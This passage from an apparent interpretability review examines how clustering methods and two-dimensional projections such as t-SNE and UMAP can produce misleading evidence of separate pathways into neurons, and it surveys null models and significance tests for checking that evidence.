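The silhouette score is close to 1 for a sample deep inside its group and 0 for one on the border. It is undefined for a single group, so the search starts at k = 2 and can never select k = 1. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* bases its polysemanticity index on a search from k = 2 to 5. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) instead always divides a neuron's examples into two groups, then measures how different they are.

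### Agglomerative clustering

Agglomerative clustering starts with every sample in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until only one remains. The merges form a tree, and a researcher gets the final clusters by cutting it at a chosen distance, which keeps only the merges between clusters no farther apart than that.

The user has to choose a distance between samples, a rule for extending it to clusters (the *linkage*), and the cut-off. Average linkage, for example, uses the mean distance between the members of one cluster and the members of the other. Foote measures distance as 1 minus the cosine similarity and cuts at 0.5, or an angle of 60 degrees.

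This method can return one cluster, if every merge happens below the cut-off, or effectively none, if every sample is left on its own. But the cut-off is an absolute number, and the distance between profiles can vary for reasons unrelated to pathways. With an extra input that is always on, the toy neuron's A and B profiles are only 0.18 apart, so a cut-off of 0.5 would merge them.

Noise can instead split one pathway into many clusters. Suppose a neuron has a single pathway, and each sample's profile is the sum of a shared vector of length 1 and its own randomly directed vector of length r. With many upstream units, the random vectors are almost perpendicular to one another and to the shared vector, so the similarity between any two profiles is about 1/(1 + r²). At r = 1.1 the similarity is 0.45 and the distance is 0.55, which is too large for any profiles to merge, so a hundred samples form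 a hundred clusters.

### HDBSCAN

HDBSCAN treats clusters as dense regions with sparser regions between them. The documentation of hdbscan, a software library, describes five steps:

1. Adjust the distances for density. A sample's *core distance* is the distance to its m-th nearest neighbour, where the user chooses m. The new distance between two samples is the largest of three numbers: their original distance and their two core distances. This moves isolated samples away from everything else, so that a stray sample is less likely to form a bridge between two dense regions.
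2. Connect all the samples by the network of links with the smallest total length, which is called the minimum spanning tree.
3. Remove the links in order, longest first, so that the network breaks into smaller and smaller pieces.
4. Ignore any piece smaller than a minimum size that the user has set. The samples in such a piece count as having dropped out of the larger group, which otherwise continues as before.
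5. Select the groups that last longest as the links are removed, without selecting both a group and one of its own parts.

HDBSCAN measures how long a group lasts in terms of λ = 1/distance. For each sample in the group, it subtracts the λ at which the group formed from the λ at which the sample left. The sum of these differences is the group's *stability*.

For example, suppose six samples lie on a line at 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12, with m = 1 and a minimum cluster size of 3. The longest link, of length 8, breaks at λ = 1/8 and leaves two groups of three. These last until λ = 1, so each has a stability of 3 × (1 − 1/8) = 2.625. The full set lasts from λ = 0 to λ = 1/8, so its stability is 6 × 1/8 = 0.75. HDBSCAN selects the two groups because their combined stability, 5.25, is higher than that of the full set. A seventh sample at 6 would drop out when the links of length 4 broke, and HDBSCAN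 would label it as noise.

HDBSCAN can return no clusters by labelling every sample as noise. According to hdbscan's *API Reference*, it can return exactly one cluster only if the user turns on an option for it. Without that option, a neuron with one pathway will seem to have either no clusters, or two or more if chance variations in density split the samples into large enough pieces.

Bağcı and colleagues point out that HDBSCAN, unlike k-means, takes the number of clusters from the data, but the number also depended heavily on their settings. In one layer of DINOv2, an image model, they found an average of about 4 clusters per neuron when they used the 60,000 strongest samples and about 8 when they used 400,000. Lowering the minimum cluster size from 1,000 samples to 750 then raised the average to 11.4. They changed these settings to get about as many units as the sparse autoencoders they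 were comparing against, which are auxiliary networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a few active features out of many. This is reasonable for a fair comparison, but it means that the average of 8 isn't an estimate of how many pathways run into a typical neuron.

### Cutting a bell curve in half

A clustering can look convincing when there is nothing to find. Suppose all the samples come from one bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a researcher runs k-means with k = 2. The algorithm cuts the curve at 0. The average of the positive half is √(2/π), or about 0.80, so the two centres are at −0.80 and +0.80. The variance around the centres is

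1 − 2/π ≈ 0.36.

The total variance was 1, so the two clusters "explain" 64% of it. Three clusters would explain 81%, and four would explain 88%.

A continuum looks even more clustered. If the toy neuron's inputs are spread evenly between pure A and pure B, splitting the range in the middle explains 75% of the variance and gives an average silhouette of 0.63, which many researchers would accept as a sign of real clusters.

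The percentages are much lower with many upstream units. If the longest direction of a bell-shaped cloud accounts for 10% of its total variance, splitting the cloud in two across that direction explains only 6.4% of the total. So no fixed percentage separates real clusters from artificial ones. Researchers have to compare the result with what the same algorithm produces on similar data without clusters.

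### Tests for the existence of clusters

The *gap statistic* makes this comparison for each k. The reference data are usually samples spread evenly over a box that is as large as the range of the actual data. The statistic is

Gap(k) = (average of log W on the reference data) − (log W on the actual data),

and the user takes the smallest k for which Gap(k) is at least Gap(k + 1), minus an allowance for simulation error. Going from one cluster to two lowers log W by 1.01 for the bell curve and by 1.39 for evenly spread data. Gap(2) is therefore about 0.4 below Gap(1), and the answer is one cluster.

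An evenly filled box is a poor model of attribution profiles because they can differ from it without having any clusters. Profiles rescaled to length 1 all lie on the surface of a sphere, and most upstream units contribute little to any one sample.

SigClust, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2008, uses a more realistic reference. Its null hypothesis is that the data come from a single Gaussian distribution, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve (*Statistical Significance of Clustering using Soft Thresholding*, 2013). The test statistic is the *cluster index*, the variation within the two k-means clusters divided by the total variation. For a one-dimensional bell curve, the index is 0.36. SigClust estimates the covariance of the data, simulates many datasets from a Gaussian with that covariance, and runs k-means with k = 2 on each. The p-value is the proportion of simulated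 datasets with a smaller cluster index than the real one.

The covariance is hard to estimate with only 100 samples and thousands of upstream units. *Powerful Significance Testing for Unbalanced Clusters* (2023) reports that an adjustment called soft thresholding improves the estimate and makes SigClust more likely to detect real clusters. *Consistency of Lloyd's Algorithm Under Perturbations* (2023) describes another version, which reduces the data to a few dimensions before running the test. *Statistical Significance for Hierarchical Clustering* (2014) adapts SigClust to the trees that agglomerative clustering produces.

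The *dip test* checks whether data on a line have more than one peak. It finds the single-peaked distribution closest to the data and measures the largest difference between the two cumulative distributions. Attribution profiles have many dimensions, so a researcher has to project them onto a line first. Projecting them onto the line between two cluster centres can bias the test towards finding two peaks, because the clustering has already separated the samples along that direction.

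The tests can disagree. The following table shows the result each test would give on four kinds of data along a line, given a large sample.

| Data | Variance explained by two clusters | Gap statistic | SigClust | Dip test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bell curve | 64% | One cluster | No evidence of clusters | One peak |
| Even spread | 75% | One cluster | Rejects a single Gaussian | One peak |
| Two equal groups at −1 and +1, each with standard deviation 0.3 | 92% | Two clusters | Rejects a single Gaussian | More than one peak |
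| 98% in one bell curve, 2% in another five standard deviations away | 53% | One cluster | No evidence of clusters | One peak, unless the sample is enormous |

SigClust rejects a single Gaussian for the even spread, because the spread's cluster index of 0.25 is well below the bell curve's 0.36. The rejection is correct, since the data aren't Gaussian, but it is misleading when looking for pathways, because the data have no clusters either. *Non-Parametric Cluster Significance Testing with Reference to a Unimodal Null Distribution* (2016) argues for this reason that SigClust is unsuitable for data that aren't normally distributed, and proposes a single-peaked distribution as the reference instead. The warning applies to attribution profiles in particular, because if the upstream units are ReLUs, many contributions are exactly zero and the rest may be very skewed, so SigClust could reject a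 single Gaussian for almost every neuron.

The dip test handles the even spread correctly, but it misses clusters that overlap so much that they form a single peak. The sum of two equal bell curves has two peaks only if their centres are more than two standard deviations apart.

In the last row, all three tests miss a small, clearly separate group. k-means with k = 2 cuts the large group near its middle, because that explains 53% of the variance, while isolating the small group would explain only 33%. The example resembles Foote's neuron with one common and one rare behaviour. *Powerful Significance Testing for Unbalanced Clusters* is about this weakness of SigClust. Agglomerative clustering is better at finding a small, distant group, and so is HDBSCAN if the group is larger than its minimum cluster size.

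### Testing on the data that defined the clusters

An ordinary significance test on the means of two clusters can't show that they are separate groups, because it finds a difference even when k-means has split a single bell curve in half. With 100 samples, each half has about 50, the means are 1.6 apart, and the standard error of the difference is about 0.12, so the t-statistic is about 13 and the p-value is practically zero. The test assumes that the groups were chosen without looking at the data, but k-means chooses them to be as far apart as possible. *Post-clustering difference testing* (2022) calls this double dipping, a term from neuroscience.

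Gao, Bien and Witten (*Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, 2020) developed a test for differences between clusters that accounts for using the same data to find and compare them. They simulated 2,000 datasets with no real clusters, split each into three using average linkage, and compared two of the three at random. The ordinary test gave far too many small p-values, while theirs gave the right number.

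Their method moves the two groups of samples towards or away from each other along the line between their means and finds the distances at which the algorithm would still return the same two clusters. In one of their examples, the means were 4 apart, and the algorithm would have returned the same clusters at any distance from 2.8 upwards. The p-value is the probability of a distance of at least 4, given that it is at least 2.8 and that the true means are equal. An ordinary test would leave out the condition that the distance is at least 2.8, even though the algorithm would not have returned these two clusters at a smaller distance, so no one would have tested them.

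This method works for agglomerative clustering. Chen and Witten developed a version for k-means in 2023, according to *Hierarchical Clustering With Confidence* (2025). That paper also presents its own test for agglomerative clustering, which adds randomness to the merging and detects real differences more often than the earlier tests.

Gao and colleagues assume that the features have equal variance and are independent. Attribution profiles usually violate both assumptions, because some upstream units contribute far more than others and units that detect related things are active together.

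The other problem is that the test checks whether two groups have equal means, and the two halves of a continuum also have different means. If a neuron's profiles vary gradually between A and B, a small p-value would be correct but would not be evidence of two separate pathways. To distinguish two clusters from a continuum, a researcher needs a test for a gap or dip between the groups.

### New samples and repeated runs

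Gao and colleagues show that splitting the samples into one set for finding the clusters and another for testing them does not solve the problem if the researcher assigns the new samples to the old clusters and then compares their means. In the bell curve example, clustering the first set gives a boundary near 0. New samples from the same curve fall on both sides of it, again with averages close to −0.80 and +0.80, and the clusters again explain about 64% of the variance.

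New samples are more useful for testing something that assigning them to clusters doesn't guarantee. For example, one could fit a single Gaussian and a mixture of two to the first set, then compare the probability each assigns to the second set. The mixture won't assign a higher probability if it has only split one bell curve in two. One could also assign new samples to clusters using only their upstream profiles, then compare their downstream effects, which weren't used to define the clusters.

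Repeating the clustering has the same weakness as assigning new samples. On a bell curve, k-means puts the boundary near the mean every time, whichever starting centres and samples the researcher uses. In many dimensions, it consistently cuts a stretched cloud across its longest direction. A perfectly round cloud has no longest direction, so the cut varies from run to run. Runs may therefore agree only because the cloud is longer in one direction than in the others. Disagreement is more informative, because it is a reason to distrust the clusters.

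Bağcı and colleagues ran their method three times on identical data, and the resulting units were 92% similar on average. The method has no random starting point, so this shows that the computation is reproducible, but it isn't evidence for or against the profiles containing separate groups.

### Null models for attribution profiles

Recent work on neurons includes some controls. The 2025 polysemanticity index compares each neuron's silhouette score with those of randomly rotated copies of its data. But rotation leaves every distance unchanged, so the copies contain the same clusters, and the comparison can't show whether those clusters are real. The index also groups a separate model's descriptions of image patches rather than attribution profiles.

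Bağcı and colleagues compared the units they got from clustering with units made by dividing each neuron's weights at random. They scored the similarity of the images that most strongly activate each unit, out of 100. Random division scored 35 and clustering scored 63, so simply having more units would not have helped as much. The profiles could still form a continuum rather than separate clusters, since cutting a continuum into neighbouring stretches would also produce groups of similar images.

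In one setting, HDBSCAN split 673 of a layer's 768 neurons. We can't interpret that number without knowing how many neurons the same procedure would split if none had separate pathways. The null models described below are proposed ways to find out.

SigClust can be adapted to the researcher's clustering algorithm by comparing the real profiles with simulated Gaussian ones. For each neuron, the researcher simulates as many profiles as there are real ones from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance, rescales them to length 1 if the real ones were rescaled, and runs the same algorithm with the same settings. If HDBSCAN finds six clusters in the real profiles and usually finds five in the simulated ones, the six are weak evidence of distinct groups. Since real contributions are skewed and often zero, a stricter version would also give each entry the same distribution of values as in the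 real data.

Selecting only strongly activating samples can itself produce clusters. Suppose a neuron has four upstream units, each with weight 1 and each independently active on 1% of inputs. About 98.5% of the inputs that activate the neuron will have exactly one active unit, so their profiles will form four clusters of identical profiles. These clusters are real, but each consists of a single connection rather than a group of units that tend to be active together. To test for this, one could shuffle each upstream unit's contributions separately across the whole dataset, then select the samples with the highest sums. Shuffling preserves how often and how strongly each unit contributes but removes any tendency for particular units to be active together. Clusters that still appear after shuffling don't depend on that tendency.

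Similar images tend to produce similar activations even in a network with random weights, so a dataset with many near-identical photographs of boars could produce a boar cluster without any training. To check for this, one could run the full procedure, including the selection of the strongest samples, on a network with the same architecture and random weights. If the trained and untrained networks give similar numbers of clusters, those numbers probably reflect the images and the architecture. A difference would be harder to interpret, because training also changes how sparse the activations are.

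Lipstick and boars look different, so they probably activate different upstream units throughout the previous layer. Their profiles might therefore form two clusters for almost any neuron, whatever its weights. A permutation test can check whether the clusters depend on the neuron's weights or only on its stimuli. The test keeps the samples and their upstream activations, randomly reassigns the neuron's weights to the upstream units, and recomputes the profiles. Repeating this 999 times gives a range of cluster indices to compare with the real one.

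If the real weights separate the lipstick and boar images better than almost all the permuted weights do, the neuron draws particularly on the units in which the two groups differ. But if the neuron's only large weight is on an upstream unit that is active for both groups, its real profiles will form one cluster, while many of the permutations will produce two. The images differ in other upstream units, but those units have little weight in the real neuron.

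If real and permuted weights do equally well, the result is harder to interpret. The toy neuron's four weights are all 1, so permuting them changes nothing, even though A and B reach it by separate routes. In such a case, the clusters don't depend on how the neuron's weights are arranged, and a researcher could have found them by comparing the upstream activations directly. The neuron may still have two pathways, but the clusters aren't evidence that it differs from its neighbours in this respect.

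In a related comparison in GPT-2 small, Foote clustered the samples once by the activations each neuron receives and once by the products of those activations and the neuron's weights. Including the weights reduced the typical distance within clusters from 0.31 to 0.21 and increased the distance between them from 0.63 to 0.73. He concluded that the weights help identify the information relevant to the neuron.

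That may be right, but a few very large weights could have a similar effect wherever they were, because they would reduce each profile to a handful of entries. Repeating the analysis with permuted weights would help to distinguish the two explanations. The distances between clusters are also less impressive than they look, because if Foote used average linkage, as his diagrams suggest, the cut-off of 0.5 guarantees that any two clusters are on average more than 0.5 apart.

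Permutation also introduces a bias. The samples all strongly activate the real neuron, so the real profiles all have large positive sums, which makes them more alike. Permuted profiles need not have large positive sums. A fairer comparison might use the weights of other neurons in the same layer that respond strongly to the same samples.

Testing a whole layer will produce some false positives under any null model. At the usual 5% threshold, a layer of 768 neurons with no clusters would yield about 38 significant results on average. A stricter threshold reduces that number but requires more simulations per neuron, since 999 simulations can't give a p-value below 0.001.

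## What can a two-dimensional projection of the profiles show?

An attribution profile may have thousands of entries, too many to plot directly. Researchers often draw a two-dimensional *projection* instead, in which each sample is a dot and samples with similar profiles should lie close together. Dreyer and colleagues illustrate their clusters this way. Two separate groups of dots can persuade a reader more easily than a silhouette score, but how much the separation means depends on how the projection method placed the dots.

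A plane can't reproduce most sets of distances between profiles. For example, 100 profiles can all be equally far from one another if there are at least 99 upstream units, but at most three points in a plane can be. The three common methods, PCA, t-SNE and UMAP, differ in which distances they distort.

### PCA

*Principal component analysis* (PCA) finds the direction along which the profiles vary most, then, among the directions at right angles to it, the one along which they vary most. Each dot in the plot shows one sample's position along these two directions. For the toy neuron, whose profiles are (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), the first direction runs from one profile to the other, so A and B inputs land at opposite ends. If the inputs change gradually from A to B, the dots fill the space between the two ends.

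Projecting points onto straight axes can shorten the distance between them but never lengthen it. So if a PCA plot has an empty strip between two groups of dots, any two samples on opposite sides are at least as far apart in the original space as the strip is wide.

The absence of a gap is much weaker evidence. Two equally large groups whose centres are a distance Δ apart contribute a variance of Δ²/4 along the line between their centres. If two other upstream units vary independently of each other and of the pathways, each with a standard deviation well above Δ/2, the first two PCA axes will mostly reflect those units, and the groups can overlap completely. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) plots a set of human genomes in which one group overlaps with others on the first two axes and separates from them only on the third.

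The smaller the share of variance on the two axes, the more the projection leaves out. The share was 49% for the mouse brain cells in the same review but less than 7% for paragraphs from Wikipedia. A small share is especially hard to interpret when there are few samples. With 100 samples of pure noise in 2,000 upstream units, the first two components account for about 3% of the variance, whereas two directions chosen before seeing the data would account for 0.1%.

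### t-SNE and UMAP

t-SNE gives up on most distances and tries to keep each sample's nearest neighbours close to it. It first turns the distances dᵢⱼ between profiles into probabilities that sample i would pick sample j as its neighbour:

p(j|i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²), where k runs over all samples except i.

The width σᵢ differs from sample to sample. The user sets a *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of close neighbours each sample should have, and the algorithm adjusts every σᵢ to match it. A sample that divides its probability equally among 30 others has a perplexity of 30. The algorithm then averages the two directions to get one affinity per pair,

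Pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n,

where n is the number of samples. In the picture, the affinity Qᵢⱼ of two dots a distance D apart is proportional to 1/(1 + D²). The algorithm moves the dots step by step to reduce

Σ Pᵢⱼ log(Pᵢⱼ / Qᵢⱼ).

Two dots behave as if they attract each other when Pᵢⱼ is greater than Qᵢⱼ and repel each other when it is smaller. The penalty is large for placing close neighbours far apart and small for placing distant samples side by side.

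UMAP links each sample to its k nearest neighbours, and the user sets k. The weight of a link is

exp(−(dᵢⱼ − ρᵢ) / σᵢ),

where ρᵢ is the distance to the nearest neighbour. The algorithm chooses σᵢ so that each sample's weights add up to log₂ k. It then merges the weights from the two directions, pulls linked dots together and pushes other pairs apart. Another setting, the *minimum distance*, controls how tightly linked dots can pack. A low value produces dense clumps and a high value spreads the same samples out, so the compactness of a UMAP island is partly the user's choice.

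De Bodt and colleagues explain that UMAP's clusters are more compact than t-SNE's because UMAP uses stronger attraction. *Reviewer #2* (2025) also attributes the main difference between the methods to how they lay out the dots, not how they model neighbours.

Both methods can produce different arrangements depending on where the dots start, so many implementations start from an informative layout, such as a PCA plot, instead of random positions.

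### Gaps, densities and cluster sizes

Because σᵢ adapts to each sample's surroundings, t-SNE removes differences in density. If every distance within a group becomes ten times as large, its σᵢ do too, and the probabilities within the group stay the same. *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson, 2016) shows two clusters that come out about the same size in the plot, although one is ten times as spread out as the other in the data. Equally tight clusters of boar images and lipstick images are therefore no evidence that the two pathways are equally consistent.

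The method also stretches gaps. Affinity falls very quickly with distance in the original space, but only in proportion to about 1/D² in the picture, so two dots must be much further apart than their profiles were to reproduce a low affinity. The table below gives each affinity relative to that of two identical samples, and the distance in the picture that would match it exactly.

| Distance between profiles, in units of σ | Relative affinity | Matching distance in the picture |
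|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.011 | 9.4 |
| 4 | 0.0003 | 55 |

A wide gap in a t-SNE plot can come from a modest difference in the distance between profiles. Increasing that distance from 3σ to 4σ makes the matching distance in the plot almost six times as large. Actual plots are less extreme, because a layout can't match every pair at once and pairs with tiny affinities have little influence on it.

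The projection also distorts how strong a cluster looks, because adding the same constant C to every squared distance doesn't change the picture. The addition multiplies every term in the numerator and denominator of p(j|i) by exp(−C/2σᵢ²), and this factor cancels.

Individual variation in attribution profiles has nearly this effect. In two groups of noisy profiles like those in the previous section, each profile is the sum of its group's shared vector, of length 1, and a random vector of length r. If the two shared vectors are at right angles, the squared distance between two profiles is about 2r² within a group and 2 + 2r² between groups.

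| r | Share of each profile's squared length due to the pathway | Silhouette in the original space |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% | 0.90 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.29 |
| 3 | 10% | 0.05 |

t-SNE would draw nearly the same two islands in all three cases. The groups exist in each, but in the last one they explain only a tenth of what the neuron receives. This insensitivity is useful for finding a weak pattern in noisy profiles and misleading for judging how separate two pathways are.

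In *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) used this cancellation to prove that for any clustered dataset, there is another with a silhouette score arbitrarily close to zero for which t-SNE has exactly the same possible outputs. They built such an "impostor" from measurements of 2,638 blood cells, and its t-SNE plot was essentially indistinguishable from the original's. The UMAP plots of the two datasets were also alike except for the positions of the clusters, as one would expect from UMAP's formula, in which subtracting ρᵢ cancels any constant added to all the distances.

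Earlier theory mostly concerned the opposite direction, from clusters in the data to clusters in the picture. *Clustering with t-SNE, provably* (Linderman and Steinerberger, 2017) proved that the algorithm's early phase, when it temporarily strengthens the attraction between points, can recover well-separated clusters. *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization* (2018) points out that clusters could shrink during this phase and still collapse into one another. According to Bergam and colleagues, that work then established a guarantee for a broad class of well-separated clusters. Strong clusters in the data therefore usually produce islands in the picture, but neither result supports the reverse inference.

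Continuous data can also break into islands. De Bodt and colleagues plotted 20,300 cells from developing brain tissue, which vary gradually with age. UMAP and especially t-SNE emphasised clusters and didn't show the continuous development, while two other methods showed it. De Bodt and colleagues also warn that in plots of human genomes, a child with parents from different continents may appear inside one parental cluster instead of between the two. Similarly, a sample that reaches a neuron partly by pathway A and partly by pathway B could appear inside one island, which would hide the evidence that the pathways form a continuum.

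In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) reviewed 136 papers on visual data analysis, of which 75 used t-SNE and 31 used UMAP. They consider both methods suitable for finding neighbours, clusters and outliers, but not for comparing distances or densities or for judging how separate two classes are. Many of the papers used them for these unsuitable purposes. More than 40% gave no reason for their choice of method, and three of the twelve researchers interviewed for the study said they used UMAP because reviewers might criticise another method.

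### Pictures made from 100 samples

t-SNE is difficult to apply to a neuron represented by 100 samples because the common default perplexities of 30 and 50 can exceed the number of samples that use a rarer pathway.

Suppose 10 of the 100 samples activate the neuron through a second pathway, and their profiles are equally close to one another and equally far from the other 90. At a perplexity of 30, nine close neighbours are too few, so t-SNE must assign about 27% of each sample's neighbour probability to samples from the other pathway. This holds however far away those samples are, because t-SNE increases σᵢ until the perplexity reaches 30. With only two samples on the second pathway, the figure is 59%. UMAP has a milder version of the problem. At k = 15, each sample's weights must add up to 3.9, but in a group of three, the other two samples can contribute at most 2, so the rest must come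 from outside the group.

Lowering the perplexity can instead produce clumps that aren't in the data. Wattenberg and colleagues drew 500 points from a single round Gaussian cloud in 100 dimensions, and the plot showed dramatic clumps at a perplexity of 2. Someone who adjusts the perplexity until structure appears will probably find some even if the data has none.

Bergam and colleagues also proved that t-SNE plots can't show extreme outliers as extreme. Each sample's probabilities add up to 1 even if all its neighbours are remote, so t-SNE always pulls it towards the rest. In one test on 5,050 records of financial activity, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the frauds in with ordinary records, while PCA kept most of the frauds apart.

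This conflicts with Jeon and colleagues' view that t-SNE is suitable for finding outliers, which rests partly on a study of how well people performed the task. Plots may help people see which samples lie at the edge of a cluster but still hide samples that are far from all the others. For a rare pathway with two or three samples, finding those distant samples matters more, so a list of the largest distances between profiles is a safer guide.

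When there are many more upstream units than samples and individual variation dominates the profiles, all the distances between profiles become nearly equal. Bergam and colleagues made t-SNE produce very different pictures of 200 equally distant points by changing the squared distances between them by 1% or less. They chose these changes deliberately, so ordinary noise may not have such large effects. But a picture of nearly equidistant profiles may still depend on differences too small to be evidence about the neuron.

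Adding a single sample can also change the whole plot. In another experiment, Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated them as expected. They then added one point at the overall average, and the two clusters disappeared from the plot. If the squared distance between two typical samples is about 2r², the squared distance from the average to each sample is only about r², so the average becomes almost every sample's nearest neighbour. UMAP was less sensitive to one such point, but adding several could still change the shapes of the clusters considerably. A profile averaged over a whole image might have the same effect, since averaging removes much of its individual variation.

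Near-duplicates form separate clusters. In de Bodt and colleagues' t-SNE plots of human genomes, some of the small clusters were single families. Samples taken from one photograph could likewise form a cluster in a neuron's plot.

### The dispute in single-cell biology

Biologists have argued about two-dimensional projections for longer than interpretability researchers have. They measure the activity of thousands of genes in individual cells and often use t-SNE or UMAP to look for cell types.

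Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, called for an end to the practice. They compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the full data with its 30 nearest in the projection. The average dissimilarity was consistently above 0.7, where 1 means no overlap, which corresponds to sharing fewer than 14 of the 30 neighbours. Changing UMAP's neighbourhood size from 5 to 50 also made whole cell populations seem to appear or disappear in one of two experimental conditions.

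For their best-known argument, Chari and Pachter trained a network to arrange cells in the shape of an elephant while preserving distances as well as possible. The elephant preserved the distances between cell types and the spread within each type about as well as t-SNE and UMAP plots did. They concluded that the shapes in such plots are arbitrary and that the plots are counterproductive even for exploration.

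Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, responded only to the elephant argument. They reproduced the numbers but objected that both measures are based on distances, which t-SNE and UMAP aren't designed to preserve. Instead, they measured how often a cell's neighbours in the picture were of the same type as the cell. This was above 90% for t-SNE and UMAP and below 62% for the elephant and PCA. The cell types came from earlier clustering, which could have favoured methods that emphasise clusters, so they repeated the test on simulated cells with known types and reached the same conclusion.

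The two groups disagree mainly about how to interpret the measurements. Lause and colleagues found that the projections preserved fewer than 40% of each cell's ten nearest neighbours, broadly in line with Chari and Pachter's result. Most of a cell's neighbours in the projection weren't among its nearest neighbours in the original data, but they are usually cells of the same type. That is good enough for exploring a dataset with distinct cell types, and the elephant comparison doesn't show otherwise.

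The reply by Lause and colleagues is less reassuring for someone studying a neuron, because they tested whether existing groups stay together in the plot, not whether t-SNE shows separate clusters where there are no groups. They also found that silhouette scores were much higher in the t-SNE and UMAP plots than in the original data, and took this as a sign that the original distances are a poor guide in high dimensions. They may be right about cells, whose types biologists can check in other ways. But for a neuron with an unknown number of pathways, the increase could equally be the exaggeration that Bergam and colleagues describe.

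Both sides agree that the plots distort distances and shouldn't be used for further calculations. Lause and colleagues want researchers to use the full data to test any hypothesis they get from a plot, and *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021) recommends experimental validation. Researchers often skip this step. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers in biology, chemistry, physics and business frequently use projections to confirm ideas as well as to find them.

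### Checking a projection

The clustering should use the full profiles, and the two-dimensional plot should only show the resulting clusters as colours. De Bodt and colleagues advise against clustering the two-dimensional coordinates, because the clusters would reflect the projection's distortions as well as the data.

Neatly separated colours are weak evidence of distinct clusters. K-means splits a stretched cloud into one group at each end of the first PCA axis, so even a single cloud will have one colour on the left and the other on the right. Chari and Pachter describe a similar problem in popular single-cell software, which uses the same nearest-neighbour graph to find the clusters and to draw the picture, so their agreement is partly guaranteed.

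A histogram can be more informative than a scatter plot. A researcher could find two cluster centres using half of the samples, then project the other half onto the line through those centres. Because the second half had no influence on the choice of line, a single round or stretched cloud should produce one peak, while two well-separated groups should produce two. With only 50 samples left for the histogram, a shallow dip could easily be due to chance.

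A second check is to count how many of each sample's ten nearest neighbours are still among its ten nearest in the projection. Chance matters much more with 100 samples than with thousands of cells. Ten neighbours picked at random from the other 99 samples would include about one true neighbour, so 15% preservation would be hardly better than placing the dots at random. Colouring each dot by the share of its neighbours preserved shows which parts of the projection are least reliable. *Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings* presents a tool that flags doubtful placements and helps to choose the projection settings.

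A projection can preserve neighbours and still exaggerate gaps. Bergam and colleagues' impostor dataset kept the original order of all the distances, so each sample had the same neighbours and any count of preserved neighbours would be unchanged. The distances themselves did change, so a plot should come with the silhouette score of the full profiles or a grid that shows the distance between every pair of samples.

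Researchers should also redraw the projection with different starting positions and settings. For 100 samples, perplexities of 5, 10, 20 and 30 would be a useful range. Wattenberg and colleagues projected a closed, knotted loop five times at a perplexity of 2. Two runs produced a circle and the other three broke the loop in different places, while five runs at a perplexity of 50 looked identical. Breaks that move from run to run are artefacts. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence that a feature is real, particularly if all the runs start from the same PCA layout. With so few samples, researchers can also leave out each one in turn to check whether the islands depend on it.

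Finally, a researcher can use the same method to plot null data, such as the simulated or shuffled profiles from the previous section, with the same number of samples and settings. To compare the plots fairly, the researcher could mix the real plot with 19 null plots and ask a colleague who hasn't seen any of them to pick the odd one out. If the real data looked like the null data, the colleague would have a one in twenty chance of choosing the real plot. A correct choice shows only that the two kinds of data look different, so the researcher should use the stricter kind of null data, which has the same distribution of values as the real profiles.

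## What has clustering attribution profiles found in image classifiers?

This line of work began with *PURE*. Dreyer and colleagues studied ResNets with 34, 50 and 101 layers that had learned to classify ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They examined the penultimate layer, which has 512 neurons in ResNet-34 and 2,048 in the other two. Their procedure for each neuron has four steps:

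1. Find the 100 images in the ImageNet test set that activate the neuron most strongly at any position.
2. Compute each image's attribution profile over the units of the layer below, using gradient times activation.
3. Split the 100 profiles into two clusters with k-means.
4. Treat the centre of each cluster as a *virtual neuron*. For a new image, compute the profile and assign it to the nearer centre.

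Bağcı and colleagues call such a split "virtual" because it leaves the network unchanged. A researcher can classify any new photograph that activates the neuron by checking whether the photograph's profile is closer to the lipstick centre or the boar centre. But the procedure assigns every such photograph to one of the two clusters, even if it fits neither, and it splits even a neuron that responds only to coral into two virtual neurons.

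### What the two clusters contain

For neuron #1929 of ResNet-50, the split puts lipsticks in one cluster and wild boars in the other. It separates printed letters from orcas for neuron #1381, and badgers from the ketchup and mustard on hot dogs for neuron #915. Dreyer and colleagues picked #1381 and #915 as examples of neurons whose profiles separate well. Two clusters don't suit neurons such as #712 (coral structure) and #1498 (lines), which seem to respond to one thing, or #141 and #1177, which seem to respond to three.

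Neuron #1506 is harder to classify. Dreyer and colleagues describe its two clusters as white spots on dark round objects and white spots on bird wings, and consider them fairly closely related. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* describes the same neuron as responding to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks, and presents it as a typical example of a neuron with several meanings. The neuron appears to respond to one feature if the images are grouped by their white spots, and to three if they are grouped by object.

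Dreyer and colleagues checked whether the profiles form distinct groups by plotting them with UMAP, which can exaggerate the gaps between groups. They didn't compare the clusters with a null model, so k-means may have split a continuum in two.

### Clustering by activations

*PURE* was a response to an earlier method from *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues, 2023). O'Mahony and colleagues also started from the 100 images that most strongly activate a neuron, but described each image by the activations of the whole layer. They used a late layer of the classifier Inception V3, with 2,048 channels, and averaged each channel over the image. They chose the number of clusters by agglomerative clustering, then formed the clusters with k-means. After removing outliers and clusters with fewer than five images, they averaged the activations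 in each remaining cluster to get a direction in activation space, which they called a concept vector.

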